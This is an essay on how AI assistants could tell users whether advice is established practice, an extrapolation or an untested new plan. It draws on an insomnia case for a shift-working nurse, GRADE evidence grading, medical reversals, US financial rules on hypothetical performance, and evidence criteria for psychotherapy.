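# How AI assistants should signal whether advice is established practice or an untested new idea

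## Established, extrapolated and new advice

People bring AI assistants problems that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a financial adviser or a therapist, and the advice they get varies greatly in how well it has been tested. Some of it rests on hundreds of trials. Some applies the results of those trials to a person quite unlike the participants. Some is a new plan that nobody has ever followed. The *evidential status* of a piece of advice is how far researchers have tested it and how far the relevant profession accepts it. A *status label* is any word, grade or symbol that indicates this status to the user. Without a label, the user has little basis for judging the status, because an assistant can give all three kinds of advice in the same assured tone.

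For example, a nurse on day shifts has slept badly for six months. She starts rotating night shifts next month and asks an assistant what to do. For the coming weeks, the assistant tells her to keep a sleep diary, limit her time in bed to the hours she actually sleeps plus thirty minutes, get up when she can't sleep, and rise at the same time every day. She won't be able to keep a fixed rising time once the night shifts start, so it tells her to choose a four-hour block that falls within her sleep on both working days and free days, keep that block constant and move the rest of her sleep around it. Finally, it gives her a twelve-day timetable for the change-over. She moves the block forty minutes later each day until it has shifted eight hours, and once the nights begin she also naps before each shift, wears sunglasses on the way home and plays a relaxation recording in bed.

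The opening instructions are *established practice*, meaning advice that a profession recommends and that researchers have tested for the recommended use. They form the behavioural core of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I), which typically takes four to eight sessions and also addresses unhelpful beliefs about sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's 2021 guideline on behavioural treatment gave CBT-I its only strong recommendation. *Management of adult insomnia in Australia* (Sweetman, Putland and colleagues, 2026), written for six Australian organisations, still recommends offering CBT-I first. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia* (Furukawa, Sakata and colleagues, 2024) found 241 randomised trials, with 31,452 participants.

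The four-hour block is an *extrapolation*, meaning that it applies a tested method to people, conditions or aims it wasn't tested on. Limiting time in bed works by building up pressure to sleep, which requires regular hours. Retzer, Graessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of an anonymous, preventive, personalized online counselling* that this clashes with shift schedules. Anyone using the method with a night-shift worker therefore has to alter it. The twelve-day timetable is a *novel synthesis*, meaning that the assistant combined ideas that nobody has tested together.

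In financial advice, an established suggestion might be a diversified index fund for a salaried saver. Suggesting the same fund to a freelancer whose income stops for months at a time might be extrapolation, and a buying rule that the assistant invents around her invoice dates might be new advice. For a family quarrel, the established advice could be a listening exercise that couples therapists use, and the extrapolated advice could be the same exercise for two brothers. The new advice could be a three-week plan of letters and periods of silence that the assistant makes up for them.

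Whether advice is established, extrapolated or new depends on both the method and how it is used. The same advice, "Rise at the same time every day", is established for the nurse this month and an extrapolation next month because its use changes.

The shift-work case also shows that the categories can overlap. *Comparative efficacy of onsite, digital, and other settings for cognitive behavioral therapy* (2023), a review of CBT-I, excluded any trial that made shift work a condition of entry. But small trials have tested versions adapted for shift workers, with mixed results. *Behavioural therapy for shift work disorder improves shift workers' sleep* (Vallières, Pappathomas and colleagues, 2024) reported better sleep in a pilot trial with 43 night-shift workers. Retzer and colleagues fitted sleep windows to each person's roster, keeping periods in bed as consistent as possible, splitting sleep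 in two where necessary and allowing up to three hours' leeway around shift changes. Their 66 participants slept better after four weeks, but the counselled group did not improve significantly more than a waiting-list group that only filled in sleep diaries. Only 27 people completed all four diaries, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Grünberger, Höhn and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Tailored Versus Standard Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, went further and dropped every rule about regular hours. Their tailored programme came out equivalent to standard CBT-I in 55 shift workers. But it is unclear how much either programme helped, because the trial had no untreated group and participants' average score on the Insomnia Severity Index (maximum 28) had already fallen from about 24 to 15 before treatment began. The team had planned a diary-only group but gave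 it up because too few people enrolled, according to the protocol, *Efficacy study comparing a CBT-I developed for shift workers* (2024).

*Current sleep interventions for shift workers* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis which found that CBT-I helped this group on average, but too little to be clinically significant. *Prevalence and associated burden of shift work disorder (SWD)* (2026), a survey of British health workers, reports that no established guidelines exist for managing the sleep disorder that shift work causes. A few small trials have tested the four-hour block, with mixed results, and no guideline recommends it, so it is more than a guess but still unproven.

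### Accepted by the profession, tested by researchers

Calling advice "established" can mean that the profession accepts it, that someone has tested it, or both. CBT-I for an adult with ordinary hours is both accepted and tested, while the assistant's timetable, like most home remedies, is neither. Advice that is only accepted or only tested causes more trouble.

*Customary practice* is advice that a profession widely follows but that researchers have tested little. For example, doctors often prescribe sleeping pills alongside CBT-I. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommended drugs and CBT-I as separate options in its 2017 and 2021 guidelines, but did not examine whether combining them worked better than either alone. In 2025 a doctor could correctly have called the combination standard practice, but a patient who took "standard" to mean "tested" would have been mistaken. In April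 2026 the academy did examine the combination, and suggested it over drugs alone but advised against choosing it over CBT-I alone. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on low-certainty evidence. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, the panel added that a patient who cares most about sleeping longer early in treatment might reasonably choose both. The recommendations do not refute the custom, but they give doctors some guidance, though weakly supported, on a combination they had previously prescribed out of habit.

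The opposite mismatch occurs when good trials support a method that practitioners do not use. *A randomized controlled trial comparing sleep hygiene advice with a self-help book* (2025) cites a survey of Norwegian patients on sleeping pills, in which 80% would prefer treatment without drugs and fewer than 10% had been offered it. This example fits only partly, since the guidelines do recommend CBT-I and only everyday prescribing lags behind. Acceptance therefore has at least two levels, what professional bodies recommend and what patients are offered. A clearer example is any new treatment in the years between its first convincing trials and the next revision of the guideline. An assistant that relied only on guidelines would understate the evidence for such a treatment, but if it considered only the trials, it would miss any reasons the profession has for waiting, such as cost or a shortage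 of people who can deliver the treatment.

"Tested" also means only that researchers have studied a method, but a user who hears the word will probably assume that the method worked. A randomised trial has now tested the online counselling for shift workers, and it did not show that the counselling worked better than a waiting list.

### Two plans with the same chance of success

If the assistant gives the nurse a good estimate of how likely each plan is to work, it might seem unnecessary to also tell her where the estimate came from.

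*Confidence* is the probability that a speaker gives to a statement being true or a plan working. *Low-dose amitriptyline versus cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* (2025) reports that CBT-I improves sleep in about 70% to 80% of patients. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. For full remission, Furukawa and colleagues estimated that the best package, delivered in person, would raise the rate from 14% under sleep education to about 47%. Suppose the assistant uses the looser measure and gives CBT-I a 70% chance of helping, then gives its own timetable the same chance, reasoning from what researchers know about naps, light and relaxation. Its confidence in the two is the same, but its grounds are almost entirely different.

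*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Direct uncertainty* is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and can be expressed as a probability or a range. *Indirect uncertainty* is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, and communicators usually convey it through caveats or a grade, as the GRADE system does in medicine. In the paper's courtroom example, a forensic expert may testify that a DNA profile would match a random person only once in ten million times, which is a statement of direct uncertainty. Cross-examination then brings out the indirect uncertainty, such as whether the database behind the figure was large enough and relevant to the case, and whether somebody contaminated the sample.

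People can also make the reverse mistake and read the quality of the evidence as the size of the effect. Van der Bles and colleagues note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer lists processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". They share a category because the evidence of a link is about equally strong for both, but the category doesn't show how much cancer either one causes. A status label and an estimate of the odds cannot replace each other.

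The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) described the underlying idea earlier, in *A Treatise on Probability*. He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but always adds to what he called the *weight* of the argument, the amount of relevant evidence it rests on. He compared two urns, one holding equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in unknown proportions, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the urn whose contents are known. He added that the more we know about something, the less each further observation tends to change our opinion.

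We can make that last remark precise with a Beta distribution, which statisticians often use to represent a belief about an unknown success rate. It is written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* behave like counts of past successes and failures. The chance that the next case succeeds is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new success or failure adds one to the matching count. Suppose the evidence for the standard treatment counts as 100 cases, 70 of them successes (the real record is far longer, but 100 keeps the arithmetic simple), and the reasoning behind the assistant's timetable counts as 3 cases.

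| | Standard treatment, worth 100 cases | Assistant's timetable, worth 3 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Beta(70, 30) | Beta(2.1, 0.9) |
| Chance that it helps the next user | 70% | 70% |
| The same chance after five failures | 70/105, about 67% | 2.1/8, about 26% |
| The same chance after five successes | 75/105, about 71% | 7.1/8, about 89% |
| Chance that it helps fewer than half of all users | close to zero | about 21% |
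| Chance that the next five users all fail | about 0.3% | about 3.8% |

If five of the nurse's colleagues try the standard treatment and none of them improves, she has little reason to give up on it, because they were probably unlucky. But she should drop the timetable if five colleagues try it and none improves. The last row of the table matters to whoever runs the assistant, because an assistant may give much the same plan to thousands of people, while a human adviser gives an improvised plan to one client. If the assistant's plan is bad, it is bad for most of those people at once. Each user faces the same odds with the timetable as with the standard treatment, but five failures in a row are about twelve times as likely with the timetable.

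A status label helps the nurse decide how closely to watch a plan's results and whether to get a second opinion. Keynes himself doubted that weight had much practical significance, and found it hard to think of a clear example in which it ought to change a decision. He has a point about single choices that nobody can revisit. If the nurse had to commit tonight to one plan for life, and both plans had equal benefits and a 70% chance of working, the weight of the evidence would give her no reason to prefer either. But few decisions about health, money or family are like that. She can try a plan for three weeks and stop, or ask a sleep clinic first. Keynes conceded that when we know little but could learn more, the best course will often be to learn more.

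The weight of evidence behind a plan also affects how confident a user can be that it is safe. If 100 people have followed the plan and none came to serious harm, a true rate of harm above about 3% is implausible by the usual 95% standard. If only 3 people have followed it without harm, the true rate could still be 60%. A 70% chance of success doesn't show how many people have tried the plan or what rates of harm their results rule out.

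The Beta example captures only part of indirect uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues separate their distinction from the one statisticians make between a probability and a spread of possible probabilities. The spread in a Beta distribution is still direct uncertainty, expressed as a number. Indirect uncertainty is about whether the hundred cases should count as a full hundred. Furukawa and colleagues judged only 21 of their 241 trials to be at low risk of bias and 85 to be at high risk, so even the best-supported advice in the nurse's answer has weaker support than the raw count suggests. Someone also had to decide that the reasoning behind the timetable was worth 3 cases and not 1 or 10, and there are no data to settle that choice.

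### Plans made from tested parts

The assistant's timetable is new, even though researchers have studied the naps, light, relaxation and restricted time in bed that it combines. The most natural defence of such a combination is that the assistant only arranged existing methods, but this defence fails for two reasons.

A plan can fail more often than any of its steps. Suppose a plan has three steps, each works 90% of the time, and the plan succeeds only if all three do. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the plan works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time. It works 90% of the time if every step fails for the same people, and 70% if each fails for different people. Studying each step separately wouldn't show which of these cases applies.

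The other reason is that steps can affect one another, and then the 90% no longer holds. If the first two steps still work 90% of the time but together cut the last step's success rate to 50%, the whole plan works about 40% of the time. If each step instead makes the next one easier, so that the later two each succeed 98% of the time, the plan works about 86% of the time.

The nurse's timetable probably contains a clash of this kind. Relaxation is a common ingredient of CBT-I, yet Furukawa and colleagues found that adding it may do harm. They suggest that relaxation exercises could lead people to lie awake in bed for longer, which would counter the effect of restricting time in bed. The assistant's plan has her play the recording in bed. It also adds a nap before each shift, whereas Retzer and colleagues, following the usual rules of sleep restriction, told their participants not to nap outside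 the agreed sleep periods. A planned nap may still be a sensible way to stay alert on a ward at night, but it conflicts with another part of the plan, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Even a very large number of trials does not settle such questions. To estimate the effect of each ingredient of CBT-I, Furukawa and colleagues assumed that a combination's effect is the sum of its ingredients' effects. They found only weak signs of interactions between pairs of ingredients, but the original trials were not designed to detect any. The researchers describe their results as hypothesis-generating, and the combination their analysis favours still needs to be tested in a trial.

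Evidence that a whole treatment works also doesn't show that each part of it works. Of the 210 groups in those trials that received full cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I), 198 also received sleep hygiene education, which is advice about caffeine, exercise and a dark bedroom. The analysis found no sign that this education helped. If an assistant offers such advice alone as "part of the recommended treatment", the description is true but misleading. Sweetman and colleagues state that the advice is not sufficient on its own for chronic insomnia.

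Adapting or combining established advice doesn't always make it new. Doctors do both every day, and if every untested difference counted, all advice would be new, since no trial enrolled this nurse, on this ward, with this commute. Whether a change is a routine adjustment or a new plan depends on how likely the pieces are to interfere with one another, which is a matter of judgement. Wearing sunglasses on the way home probably has little effect on a sleep diary, whereas a nap directly affects how sleepy someone is at bedtime.

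### Calibration

Much of the research on honest uncertainty in language models aims at *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. If an assistant gives each of 100 plans a 70% chance of working, it is perfectly calibrated at that level if 70 of them work, overconfident if 50 work, and underconfident if 90 work.

An assistant could give each of 100 plans a 70% chance of working, where 50 are established practice and 50 are its own inventions. If 35 of each kind work, its estimates are perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group. But a user who is told "70%" still cannot tell whether the figure comes from a long record or a chain of reasoning, so they don't know how quickly to abandon the plan if it starts badly, or whether anyone has looked for side effects.

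In the worse case, 45 of the 50 established plans work, but only 25 of the 50 invented ones do. The total is again 70 out of 100, so the assistant would again get a perfect score on a calibration test over the whole set. Yet it gave every user the same 70% estimate, when the chance of success was 90% for those with an established plan and 50% for those with an invented one.

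## How medicine, finance and psychotherapy mark what has been tested

Some professions already label advice the way the nurse's assistant failed to. Medicine grades the evidence for treatments, US financial regulators restrict how advisers present strategies that nobody has traded, and psychologists have criteria for which therapies research supports. These rules set out what a profession asks of its members, but they don't show how well members comply or what clients understand.

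### Certainty of evidence

*Certainty of evidence* is a rating of how far readers can trust a body of studies. The most widely used rating system in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Over 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO), according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). This text is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research.

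Reviewers rate each outcome of a treatment separately, beginning with the design of the studies. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Other studies of treatments start at low, because without random assignment the people who got the treatment may have differed from the rest from the outset. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a BMJ series on the system, keeps the same starting points. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

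- risk of bias, for example when many participants dropped out or knew which treatment they were getting
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when too few people took part to pin down the effect
- publication bias, when researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished

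A serious problem normally lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, to a minimum of "very low". Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. For example, observational studies found that the odds of a head injury were about 69% lower for cyclists who wore helmets. Schünemann and colleagues consider that effect large enough to raise the rating from low to moderate.

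Compression stockings on long flights show why each outcome needs its own rating. In nine trials, the stockings cut the rate of symptomless deep-vein clots from about 10 in 1,000 low-risk travellers to 1 in 1,000, and the certainty of this evidence is high. The certainty is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the results do not rule out a small increase. It is low for swelling, because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and did not blind the measurements. An assistant that called the stockings "well tested" would therefore overstate the evidence on swelling, even though the label fits the evidence on symptomless clots.

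*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* gives the standard definitions of the four levels and describes the cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary. In *GRADE guidelines 26*, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) developed phrases to match each level for review authors to use.

| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect almost certainly lies close to the estimate | "results in a large reduction" |
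| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially | "probably results in a large reduction" |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | "may result in a large reduction" |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

This wording gives fixed meanings to *hedges*, words such as "may" or "probably" that weaken a claim. In everyday writing, a hedge can reflect anything from weak evidence to politeness, but in a review that follows the table, "may" on its own always means low certainty, whether the effect is large or small.

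Santesso and colleagues tried out their phrases in workshops and then surveyed 110 people who produce or use reviews. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a statement should convey both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. They agreed much less about the words for low certainty. 52% rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appears" and 57% rejected "suggests". Some pointed out that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not". The team dropped "appears", which a few respondents thought sounded supernatural, but kept "suggests" and "may". Most respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews, so the survey measured which phrases experts accept and did not establish whether patients understand them.

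Indirectness is GRADE's counterpart to extrapolation. Reviewers judge whether each of the population, treatment, comparison and outcome in the studies is close enough to the one in the question. For the nurse's four-hour block, both the population and the treatment differ from those in most trials of CBT-I, so a reviewer would probably lower the rating by one or two levels.

The twelve-day timetable fits the scale badly. A reviewer could decline to rate it, since no study has examined it, or could treat the trials of its ingredients as very indirect evidence and rate the certainty very low. A plan that nobody has tried would then get the same grade as an old treatment supported by a few poor studies.

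### Strength of recommendation

Guideline panels also decide how firmly to advise a treatment. This *strength of recommendation* depends partly on the certainty of the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) also lists the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value. Panels make a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and a conditional one when the balance is closer. In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure, "we recommend" means that all or almost all informed patients would follow the advice, while "we suggest" means that most would but a substantial number would not.

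According to Guyatt, panels should generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. But when Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, they found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where this can be reasonable. GRADE recognises five situations that justify a strong recommendation on weak evidence, most obviously when the patient may otherwise die. For example, the WHO strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because avian influenza kills many patients and doctors had no effective alternative. However, none of the Irish guidelines named the exception it relied on, so a reader could easily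 have taken "strong" to mean "well tested". An assistant that repeats a guideline's "strongly recommended" without the certainty rating could mislead users in the same way.

Other schemes merge strength and certainty into one symbol. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, gives each service a letter. It recommends services graded A or B. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, while a B means the benefit is smaller or the certainty is lower. A C means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small, so doctors should offer the service selectively. The task force advises against services graded D, which it has judged with at least moderate certainty to have no net benefit. An I means the evidence is insufficient to judge.

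A D therefore requires better evidence than an I, although both discourage a reader. Treating the letters as a scale from strong to weak evidence hides this difference. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) converts the letters to such a scale to test language models, and places D and I together at the lowest level.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses verbs to show how strong a recommendation is. Its guidelines tell doctors to "offer" a treatment when the panel is confident that it will do most patients more good than harm and is worth the cost, and to "consider" it when the benefit is less certain. iatroX, which makes clinical AI software, says in its blog post *Does Explaining Evidence Help Doctors Learn?* that busy readers have learned to skim past this careful language. Patients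 who see the two verbs probably won't realise that they indicate different strengths of recommendation.

### How much of medicine is well tested

An assistant cannot safely use one label for both "accepted" and "tested", because many accepted treatments lack high-certainty evidence. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) estimated how many treatments have good evidence of benefit. They took a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and early 2021 and found 1,567 treatments that reviewers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment. Only 158 of them, about one in ten, had high-certainty evidence for the main outcome. For 87, under 6% of the total, this evidence also showed a significant benefit and the reviewers judged the treatment effective.

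Most of the treatments in the paper lack good evidence on whether they work, though its title could give the impression that good evidence has shown most of them to be useless. Even among the 158 treatments with high-certainty evidence, 71 did not meet the full test of effectiveness.

Behavioural advice, which makes up most of what the nurse received, is less well supported than average. Of 247 behavioural and psychological treatments, 20 had high-certainty evidence and only 9 passed the full test. Reviews quantified the harms of 28 of them (11%), compared with 53% of drugs. When an assistant says that a behavioural method has no known side effects, the most likely reason is that nobody looked for them.

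These figures may understate how much of medicine works. Treatments with dramatic and obvious effects may never get a systematic review. The study also counts each treatment once, so a drug that millions take every day has no more influence on the result than a rarely used one. And "high" is a demanding standard, with another 472 treatments rated moderate at best. If an assistant reserved the word "tested" for high-certainty evidence, it would hardly ever use it and would put warnings on a great deal of sound advice.

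### Accepted treatments that failed

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 *medical reversals* among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. A medical reversal is an established practice that trials have found to be no better than an earlier or less intensive standard of care. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which cannot be reversals. Of the trials that tested an established practice, about 24% overturned it.

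One of these trials tested thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended for preventing clots after a stroke, although researchers had hardly tested them in stroke patients. The 2009 trial, with about 2,500 patients, found deep-vein clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. The wearers also had more adverse events (5% against 1%). High-certainty evidence supports shorter stockings for travellers on long flights. A method can be well tested for one group and useless or harmful for another, so users need to know when advice is an extrapolation.

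The 24% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may favour surprising results. In a similar count for cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

Some reversals also rest on little evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count the sleeping pill zopiclone as a reversal because of a trial in which 16 people took it, 18 had cognitive behavioural therapy and 12 took a placebo. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and for the others the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Even so, the confirmed cases show that doctors can use and recommend an ineffective treatment for years.

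### The duty to disclose a new treatment

A US national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, and it still underlies American rules on research with human subjects. The report separates practice from research by purpose. Practice aims only to help an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research aims to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge. A doctor who departs from standard treatment to help one patient is therefore not doing research merely because the treatment is new. The commission added that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage.

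The assistant's timetable counts as practice by this test because its purpose is to help the nurse. But a doctor who improvises will usually see the patient again and notice if the treatment fails. When thousands of people follow an assistant's timetable, it is close to a large experiment, with possibly nobody recording the results.

Patients depend on disclosure where the research rules don't apply. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors who offer an innovative treatment should explain how it differs from the standard approach, why they recommend it, its known or expected risks and benefits, and how much experience they and the profession have had with it. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, when a problem has no generally recognised treatment, psychologists must tell clients that the method is still developing and explain its risks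 and the alternatives.

An assistant could meet the medical standard in a few sentences. It could tell the nurse that its timetable moves her sleep gradually because night shifts make a fixed wake-up time impossible, that it doesn't know of anyone who has tried the whole plan, and that she may be dangerously sleepy on the drive home. She would learn much more from this than from the word "experimental".

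### Strategies that nobody has traded

Finance has unusually detailed rules on untried ideas, because an adviser can easily make one look successful. A *back-test* applies a strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned, but the designer can keep inventing strategies until one does well. Suppose the designer invents 100 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of beating the market in any given year, independently of the others. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of beating the market five years in a row, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The designer can then advertise a worthless strategy with a perfect five-year record.

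The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a Marketing Rule, which investment advisers have had to follow since November 2022, that restricts advertising of *hypothetical performance*. This means results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, including back-tests, model portfolios and projected returns. An adviser who advertises such results must give the intended audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. A disclaimer alone is not enough, because the adviser must also have policies to ensure that the results suit that audience's likely finances and goals. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that advisers generally would not be able to meet these conditions in advertising for a mass audience.

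The SEC brought its first case under the rule in August 2023, when it charged the adviser Titan Global Capital Management over an advertisement for a cryptocurrency strategy with annualised returns of up to 2,700%. The firm had calculated this figure by assuming that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year, and had not made this clear. A gain of about 21% every three weeks would produce such a figure over a year.

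The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has had stricter rules for brokers. As of 2025, its Rule 2210 barred them from predicting or projecting performance in most communications, although FINRA had proposed in 2023 to relax this for institutions and very wealthy investors. The rule made an exception for interactive tools that simulate investment outcomes. Under Rule 2214, a firm offering such a tool had to describe the tool's method and main assumptions, state that its projections were hypothetical, and warn that results might vary with each use. The last warning would also suit an AI assistant, which can give different plans to two people who ask the same question.

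The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) goes further and prescribes the label's wording. Under its Rule 4.41, futures trading advisers and fund operators who present simulated results in writing must put a statement right beside them. It says that the trades never took place, that the results may not properly reflect market factors such as a shortage of buyers, and that simulated programmes are "designed with the benefit of hindsight". Firms may instead use the wording of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, which adds a warning for firms with less than a year of real trading experience.

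Rules on hypothetical performance are the nearest legal models for labelling an untried strategy, but they apply only when someone quotes results. If an adviser advertises that a buying strategy built around a freelancer's invoice dates would have earned 9% a year, the figure is hypothetical performance. If an assistant suggests the same strategy without a figure, it is just as untried, but the performance rules don't require a warning. The SEC also exempts hypothetical results that a client requested without prompting, and nearly everything an assistant writes is a reply to a request. General bans on misleading clients would still apply to a human adviser in both situations.

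### Supported therapies and everyday relationship advice

The psychologists Dianne Chambless and Steven Hollon set out the best-known criteria for judging whether a psychotherapy has been shown to work in *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies* (1998). They call a therapy "efficacious" for a particular problem if at least two independent research teams have shown in sound studies that it works better than no treatment, or at least as well as a treatment already known to work. A therapy with only one such study, or several from a single team, is "possibly efficacious". One that beats a placebo or a rival treatment in two independent settings is "efficacious and specific", because attention and hope alone don't explain its benefit. The studies must define the patients clearly and use a treatment manual or its equivalent, so that other therapists can deliver the same therapy.

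David Tolin and colleagues proposed a stricter version in *Empirically Supported Treatment* (2015). They objected that a therapy can qualify with two successful trials even if other trials failed, and that a drop in symptoms may not improve a patient's daily life. Their version starts from systematic reviews of all the trials and rates the evidence with GRADE. For a "very strong" recommendation, a therapy needs high-quality evidence that it meaningfully improves both symptoms and daily functioning, and that the benefits last at least three months after treatment ends. At least one good study must also show that the therapy works outside research settings.

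In 1998, Donald Baucom and colleagues applied the Chambless and Hollon criteria to couple therapy. They rated behavioural couple therapy, which trains partners in communication and problem-solving, as efficacious for distressed couples. But the rating applies to a whole course with a trained therapist, not to a listening exercise that an assistant takes from it. In the same year, John Gottman and colleagues reported that 130 newlywed couples hardly ever used active listening when they disagreed, and that its use did not predict how their marriages turned out. Their study only observed couples, so it can't show whether teaching the exercise would help. Still, the exercise alone is closer to customary practice than its place in a tested therapy suggests.

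Most everyday relationship questions fall outside the criteria. People ask whether to lend money to a brother, how to answer a cold text message, or when to introduce a new partner to the children. These questions have no diagnosis or treatment manual, and a trial is unlikely to settle them. No one has published a count of how much relationship advice the criteria exclude, but judging by what they require, it must be nearly all of it.

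An assistant could correctly label every such answer "not empirically supported", but users would soon ignore the label. It would not help them tell a suggestion that any counsellor might make from the three-week plan of letters and silence that the assistant invented for two brothers. For relationship advice, it may be more useful to report what counsellors generally accept than what researchers have tested.

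### Questions that nobody has graded

Evidence grades apply to questions defined in advance. GRADE reviewers fix the population, treatment, comparison and outcome, then collect the studies. Ideally, two people rate the evidence independently before agreeing on a result. The ratings still involve judgement, and Howick and colleagues note that GRADE users agree well with one another only if they have been trained. A panel may take months or years, while an assistant has seconds to answer a question about one nurse's rota and commute, which no panel has considered. Automated grading of the kind OpenEvidence launched in July 2026 is fast enough, but iatroX calls it an approximation of a process designed for careful panels.

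An assistant can still use a panel's work when the user's question matches one the panel assessed. For example, it can quote the strong recommendation for CBT-I when it tells the nurse to keep a fixed rising time, and add that the recommendation doesn't cover the four-hour block. It could use GRADE's headings for indirectness as a checklist for finding where a recommendation stops applying.

The assistant has no existing evidence grade to cite for the nurse's twelve-day timetable. The rules on simulated trading and innovative treatment require a simpler kind of label, which states whether something has been done before instead of rating the evidence for it. But a trading adviser knows first-hand whether the firm has traded a strategy, and a surgeon knows whether they have performed an operation. An assistant would have to infer from its training data or a search that nobody has tried the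 timetable, and it could easily be wrong.

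## Proposals for how an assistant should signal evidential status

An assistant could signal the status of its advice by grading every answer, stating how confident it is, showing its sources, or sorting its statements by how it arrived at them. It could also warn the user only when the stakes are high, or leave out untested ideas. Companies have built some of these designs, while others exist only as draft rules. The case for each rests mostly on argument, so a shortened version of the nurse's answer appears below in each style for comparison.

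### A grade on every answer

In July 2026, OpenEvidence, a medical search engine for clinicians, launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades medical evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes how the grading works and reports that more than 900,000 American clinicians, including nurses, were using OpenEvidence by then. The system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the strength of the study designs, how far the sources agree, how precise their results are and how directly they apply to the question to produce a single letter grade.

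| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
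| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory and animal studies, or mechanistic extrapolation (reasoning from how the body works to what a treatment should do) |
| U | The system cannot assign a grade |

The best argument for automatic grades is that they can cover so many questions. OpenEvidence (2026) points out that formal graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians face, and that AI systems gloss over differences in quality when they summarise several sources. No panel will ever review this nurse's roster, but software can grade whatever studies come closest. If it graded each instruction, she might read:

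> Until your night shifts start, limit your time in bed to the hours you sleep plus thirty minutes, and get up at the same time every day. *Evidence: A.* Once your shifts rotate, keep one four-hour block of sleep constant on working days and free days. *Evidence: C.* To prepare for the nights, move that block forty minutes later each day for twelve days. *Evidence: D.*

These letters are a guess at how the definitions would apply. EvidenceGrade's main weakness is that it gives the whole answer one letter. The criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* call for a separate rating of every important outcome, including harms. The nurse's answer also mixes three kinds of advice, so if it got an A because of the trials of CBT-I, the timetable would get an A too.

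The highest and lowest grades are also ambiguous. An answer can earn an A because a current guideline strongly recommends the treatment, but strong recommendations often rest on weak studies, as the Irish guidelines showed. An A can therefore mean either that researchers have tested the advice or that a profession accepts it. A D covers both case series, in which doctors have tried the treatment on several patients, and mechanistic extrapolation, which can describe a plan that nobody has followed.

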